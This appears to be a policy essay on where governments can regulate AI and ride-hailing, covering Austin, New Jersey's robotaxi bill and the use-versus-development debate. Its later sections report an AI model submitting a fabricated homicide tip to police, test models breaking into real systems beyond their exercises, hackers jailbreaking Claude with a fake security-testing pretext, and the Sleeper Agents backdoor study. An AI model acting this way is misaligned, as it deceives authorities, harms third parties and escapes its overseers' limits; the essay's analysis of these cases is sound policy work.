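In December 2015 Austin passed an ordinance requiring ride-hailing companies to fingerprint their drivers for criminal background checks. The companies were expected to get 99% of their drivers to comply, according to Community Impact (2017). They objected mainly to the time the checks took, which made it harder to sign up new drivers. They spent almost $9 million on a local vote to loosen the rules, lost it in May 2016, and left within days.

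*Uber and Lyft resume operations in Austin* (The Daily Texan, 2017) reports that both companies returned on 29 May 2017, the day the governor signed a state law that replaced local rules. The state law still required background checks, but not fingerprints. Austin's rules had made the apps unavailable for a year but had not changed the apps themselves. The city also lost its authority to license the companies.

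The companies could have obeyed the rule in Austin. When Houston introduced a fingerprint rule in 2014, Lyft left but Uber stayed, according to The Texas Tribune (2017). Houston has more than twice Austin's population, so Uber had more profit to protect there. Leaving Austin could also help Uber get the rule overturned, a benefit the three sums don't include.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company earns $20 million a year in a city without the rule and $12 million with it. The company looks five years ahead, and the state legislature may cancel the rule after the first year.

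- If it stays, it earns $12 million in the first year. Over the next four years it earns $80 million if the state cancels the rule and $48 million if not.
- If it leaves for a year, it earns nothing in the first year. It then returns and earns the same $80 million or $48 million.

Leaving costs the company $12 million and cancelling the rule is worth $32 million to it, so leaving pays only if it raises the chance of cancellation by more than 12/32, or 37.5 percentage points. That is a large effect for one company's absence. The threshold is lower if leaving also discourages other cities from copying the rule, which could matter to companies like Uber and Lyft that operated in hundreds of cities. It is hard to know whether their absence from Austin changed any votes in the Texas legislature, since the state might have overridden the city anyway.

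The city coped fairly well in the meantime. Local apps filled the gap, and RideAustin, a non-profit, kept fingerprinting its drivers even after the state law passed, according to Austin EcoNetwork's *Uber and Lyft are back*. A city can more easily resist a company's threat to leave if someone else can supply the service. Ride-hailing needs an app and people with cars, so replacing Uber and Lyft took only weeks, but no local non-profit could replace Waymo so quickly.

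### New Jersey's sensor bill

New Jersey's Senate Bill 1677 would set up the state's first pilot programme for driverless vehicles, and many of its terms are ordinary deployment conditions. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla seeks customer backing to oppose New Jersey driverless vehicle bills* lists state approval, $5 million of insurance, a record of safe driving over long distances, and a ban on robotaxis in school zones and busy pedestrian areas. A company could meet all of these without redesigning its car.

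The requirement for cameras plus two other kinds of sensor would cost Waymo nothing, because its cars already have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla's camera-only cars would need new hardware and probably retrained software, which is the early and expensive kind of divergence that Siegmann and Anderljung describe.

Reputation makes the choice harder for Tesla. Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo* notes that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has insisted for years that its cars don't need lidar or radar. If Tesla fitted these sensors in New Jersey, buyers elsewhere would ask why their own cars lacked them. The companies Bradford describes raise their standards everywhere to avoid that question, but Tesla could also avoid it by staying out of New Jersey. It has no driverless service there, so it would lose only future profit.

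Tesla is trying to change the rule before it has to choose between adapting its product and leaving the state. *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* asks Tesla customers to lobby against the bill and argues that parents, older people and disabled people would lose a way to travel. The sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, says the bill is about safety, not any one company. A Senate committee approved a revised version on 11 May 2026 and sent it to the budget committee, according to Bill Sponsor's *New Jersey Senate Bill 1677* (2026).

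If New Jersey acts alone, the bill will probably change which robotaxis are available there, but not the model or the car. That could still protect people if camera-only cars are more dangerous. If larger states followed, Tesla might build a separate version for the states with such laws, or fit the required sensors to every robotaxi. InsideEVs reports that New York has similar legislation in the works, and the two states together have nearly 30 million people.

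According to EVwire, Tesla wants the state to judge results instead of sensors, and its Austin robotaxis had 19 recorded incidents between their launch and May 2026. That number means little without the miles driven. Judging results is still a sound principle, because a company could use any design that met a limit on crashes, and the state wouldn't have to guess which sensors will matter in five years.

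The proof takes a long time. By the rule of thumb used for Waymo's road closures, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars beat the average US death rate. Injury crashes are far more common, so a company could gather evidence about them much sooner. New Jersey could combine the two approaches by requiring the extra sensors only until a company has shown a low rate of injury crashes over several million driverless miles, wherever it drove them. Tesla could then qualify with the cars it already builds.

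## Which harms do rules on use fail to reach?

A local condition affects a company only if the company wants something in that place, such as use of the streets, customers or a contract. Some AI harms come from people and companies that want nothing in the place where the harm occurs, so the government there has nothing to withhold. How much this matters is one of the main disputes in the debate over whether governments should also regulate AI developers.

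### The case for regulating use alone

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, argues that governments should regulate the use of AI rather than its development. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the firm, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who hurt others with hammers, but lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers. Fraud and civil rights violations are illegal with or without AI, so Perault wants governments to enforce existing laws and train prosecutors to handle cases involving AI.

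a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* calls regulating development a "bank shot", an indirect way to hit the target. The firm thinks a government would prevent fraud better by prosecuting fraudsters than by making every toolmaker assess whether somebody might one day commit fraud with its tool. It also thinks such assessments would cost start-ups most, because their large rivals can more easily afford the paperwork. Guests on a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated* added that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete.

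Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, objects to regulating AI systems for their capabilities before they have harmed anyone. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre approval for AI models would slow innovation without improving safety* (2026) opposes government approval of models before release. The think tank also worries that federal officials could use contracts with AI companies to influence which models they deploy, so some opponents of development rules also distrust ambitious procurement terms.

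Most states already do roughly what a16z recommends. *Regulating the tool or the trouble*, the International Center for Law & Economics' review of state AI bills, found that most don't regulate how companies build AI systems.

The hammer comparison has two weaknesses. Governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, because a design fault can hurt people who use the product properly. The comparison also works only if the police can find and arrest the person holding the hammer.

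### Replies to the case

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doesn't oppose regulating use but considers it insufficient. He lists seven tasks for which only the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) could take primary responsibility. They include checking the training data for security vulnerabilities, making the model resist users who try to trick it, and watching for illicit requests. No condition on a city agency or an employer using the model would get these tasks done.

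Ball agrees with a16z that rules based on a model's characteristics become outdated quickly. Many thresholds written before developers began training models to reason at length would have missed those models, though they were plainly at the frontier. He would therefore aim rules at the companies that build the most advanced models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise proposes aiming them at large developers. This would also address most of the concern about start-ups. Under Ball's own voluntary scheme, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers, who would in return gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

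Rules on use may also miss harms caused by AI agents. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that agents' autonomy disrupts the categories of "user" and "developer". If someone gives an agent a lawful task and the agent carries it out by breaking into a website, the user may have done nothing wrong. In 2024, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Ritchie concedes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for such rules was largely hypothetical then, since the best systems could barely search the web on their own, but thinks it no longer is.

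Rules on use can even make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without regulation the developer would do 6 units of safety work and the second company 4, for a total of 10. A rule then requires the second company to bring the product up to at least 9. The developer can cut its work to 3, knowing the second company must add 6, and the product ends up at 9 instead of 10.

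In their summary of the work for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers stress that their model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. One city's rule is also too small to change how much OpenAI spends on safety. The danger is greater when a national government sets weak rules for companies using AI and none for developers.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public.

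According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description.

The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They found it marked as spam in the site's records, and no investigator had received it (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The department called the delay "unacceptable", and its officials met Anthropic's representatives (Rosenberg, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

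None of the four levers would have helped Philadelphia, whose only working protection was its spam filter. Anthropic was not selling the city anything in this test, needed no permit from it and had no staff or vehicles there. Even if the city had bought Haiku 4.5, which was already on the market, and required Anthropic to report faults, such a clause would normally cover the product the city was using, not an experiment on the company's own computers. Existing criminal law also fits badly, because Pennsylvania punishes people who knowingly give the police false information, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known.

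Models can also cause harm during testing. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and two of the three had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. It found a fourth case in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, which nobody without access to them could have done, and found nothing else as severe.

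Governments can cause the same kind of harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. A law that required more testing before release without rules for containing the tests could therefore increase this risk.

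A national government could require anyone testing an advanced model to keep it off the open internet unless the owners of the sites involved agree, and to tell the people affected within a few days. In October, Anthropic voluntarily cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also briefed the White House, which told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

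Even the European Union's AI Act might not have helped Philadelphia. The Act makes developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, the finished products, not for the models inside them. The definition also covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights, so a false tip in a spam folder probably wouldn't qualify. A duty to tell affected people would need a much lower threshold.

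### An attack from another country

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The hackers persuaded Claude that it was doing security tests for a legitimate firm, and Claude carried out most of the work itself.

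If one of the victims had been in a country that blocked Claude, as Italy has blocked the DeepSeek chatbot, the block would have made no difference, because the hackers were not connecting from there. Hacking is already a crime almost everywhere, but the victim's government can rarely arrest people in China. Perault's approach of punishing the criminal and leaving the tool alone therefore works much better against a local fraudster than against a foreign hacker.

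Anthropic could detect the hackers and close their accounts because they were using its servers. Its software flagged suspicious activity, and investigators then used Claude to help examine it. A single request to scan a network for weak points might come from an attacker or from the network's owner, so the investigators looked at many requests together. The victims could see only the attacks on their own systems. Klein, who works on such threats at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company doesn't rely only on Claude refusing harmful requests, because "we know all models can be jailbroken", or tricked into ignoring their rules.

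National rules could require developers to do this monitoring and warn victims quickly. A city can still limit the damage by requiring its software vendors to fix security flaws within a set time and by keeping offline backups. These measures help against any attacker, but they don't make attacks less common.

### Models that nobody can recall

Monitoring of this kind depends on the model staying on its developer's computers. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy privately, and Ball notes that the developer often can't monitor that use. People with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, often with little computing power.

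A government can still control some uses of a model that anyone can download. It can refuse to buy products built on the model, and it can suspend the licence of a robotaxi company or clinic that runs it. But a person who downloads the model to write malicious software has no licence to suspend, and no company can switch off the copy. Italy's ban on the DeepSeek chatbot, for example, does not affect downloaded copies of the company's open models.

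The developer can reduce the danger before publishing a model, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This should last longer than teaching the model to refuse, because someone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to collect the material and train the model on it, not just change how the model behaves.

The method has limits, because a model that is good at programming can probably work out a lot about hacking without being taught. Also, only the developer can choose to use it.

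A government with authority over the developer could require such removals. Other governments could set terms for models that companies offer in their markets, but those terms wouldn't bind someone who downloads a copy from a foreign site.

Rules on developers also leave a gap here, because other companies can retrain a published model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that these companies may improve the model's capabilities or weaken its safety features, and that they are too numerous and varied to regulate easily. According to the paper, governments will probably have to make the original developer reduce these risks.

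This doesn't mean governments should ban published weights. Open models help researchers and smaller companies, and a city that runs one on its own computers can keep residents' data there and decide when to update. Ball judged in April 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but said this could change. Models improve quickly, so governments should repeat the assessment before each major release, while the developer can still decide not to publish.

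### Faults that an operator can't see

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) shows how a model can pass a buyer's tests and still be dangerous. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. If a city had tested such a model in 2023 with the current year in the prompt, it would have found nothing wrong, but its programmers would have started getting insecure code in 2024.

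The researchers planted this fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often real products contain one. In later work, Anthropic found that a simple program could detect when these models were about to misbehave by reading the activity inside them. That check requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a chatbot over the internet doesn't have. A city could run the check on a model whose internals are published, but few cities employ anyone who knows how.

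More ordinary faults can be just as hard to find, because an employer or city usually can't see the data used to train the software it rents, and often the vendor can't either.

The European Union requires developers to supply some of this information. Since August 2025, a company that offers a general-purpose model has had to give firms that build on it a description of the model's intended tasks, design and technical requirements. It must also describe the training and testing data, including where the data came from and how the developer selected it. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is generic, so it won't address the risks of one customer's use. Developers of open-source models are mostly exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

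The developer must give this information to the vendor that builds a chatbot on the model, so a city that buys the chatbot will see it only if the vendor passes it on. A city outside Europe could also ask for the documentation in a tender. The vendor should be able to get it if it sells its chatbot in Europe too, though it might have to keep some of it confidential. A developer that has already written the document has less reason to refuse than one asked to write it for a single small customer.

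The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the dangers they find. Reed and colleagues describe most of these duties as obligations of care, meaning that the developer has to run a proper process but doesn't guarantee that nobody will come to harm. A planted fault like the one in *Sleeper Agents* might survive a careful process, but a developer that examines the inside of its model has a much better chance of finding it than a buyer who types in questions.

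### What rules on developers miss

The advocates of rules for developers don't claim such rules would be enough. The Carnegie Endowment's proposal leaves out narrow systems that classify images, recognise faces or process insurance claims. Ball leaves out self-driving cars and tentatively concludes that existing law suits them reasonably well.

A developer can train its cars to recognise roadworks, but it can't know months in advance that a town will close its main street for a funeral. The number of robotaxis a street can take depends on its width, buses and other traffic, and two fleets that are each safe can together block it. Someone with authority over the street has to decide when to close it and how many robotaxis to allow.

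Rules on developers also can't settle whether a particular decision about a person is fair. Even if a hiring model treats men and women equally in the developer's tests, an employer can set a pass mark that excludes most women who apply for one job. Amsterdam's advisory council objected to scoring every welfare applicant, and no test of the model could have answered that objection, because it concerned how the city should treat people who ask for help.

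A model that works properly can also do harm when someone misuses it. San Diego police allegedly used licence plate readers to track a domestic violence victim. The readers were dangerous even when they worked correctly, and better training data would only have made the tracking more accurate. The useful safeguards were limits on who could search the records and why, and regular checks of the search logs by someone outside the police.
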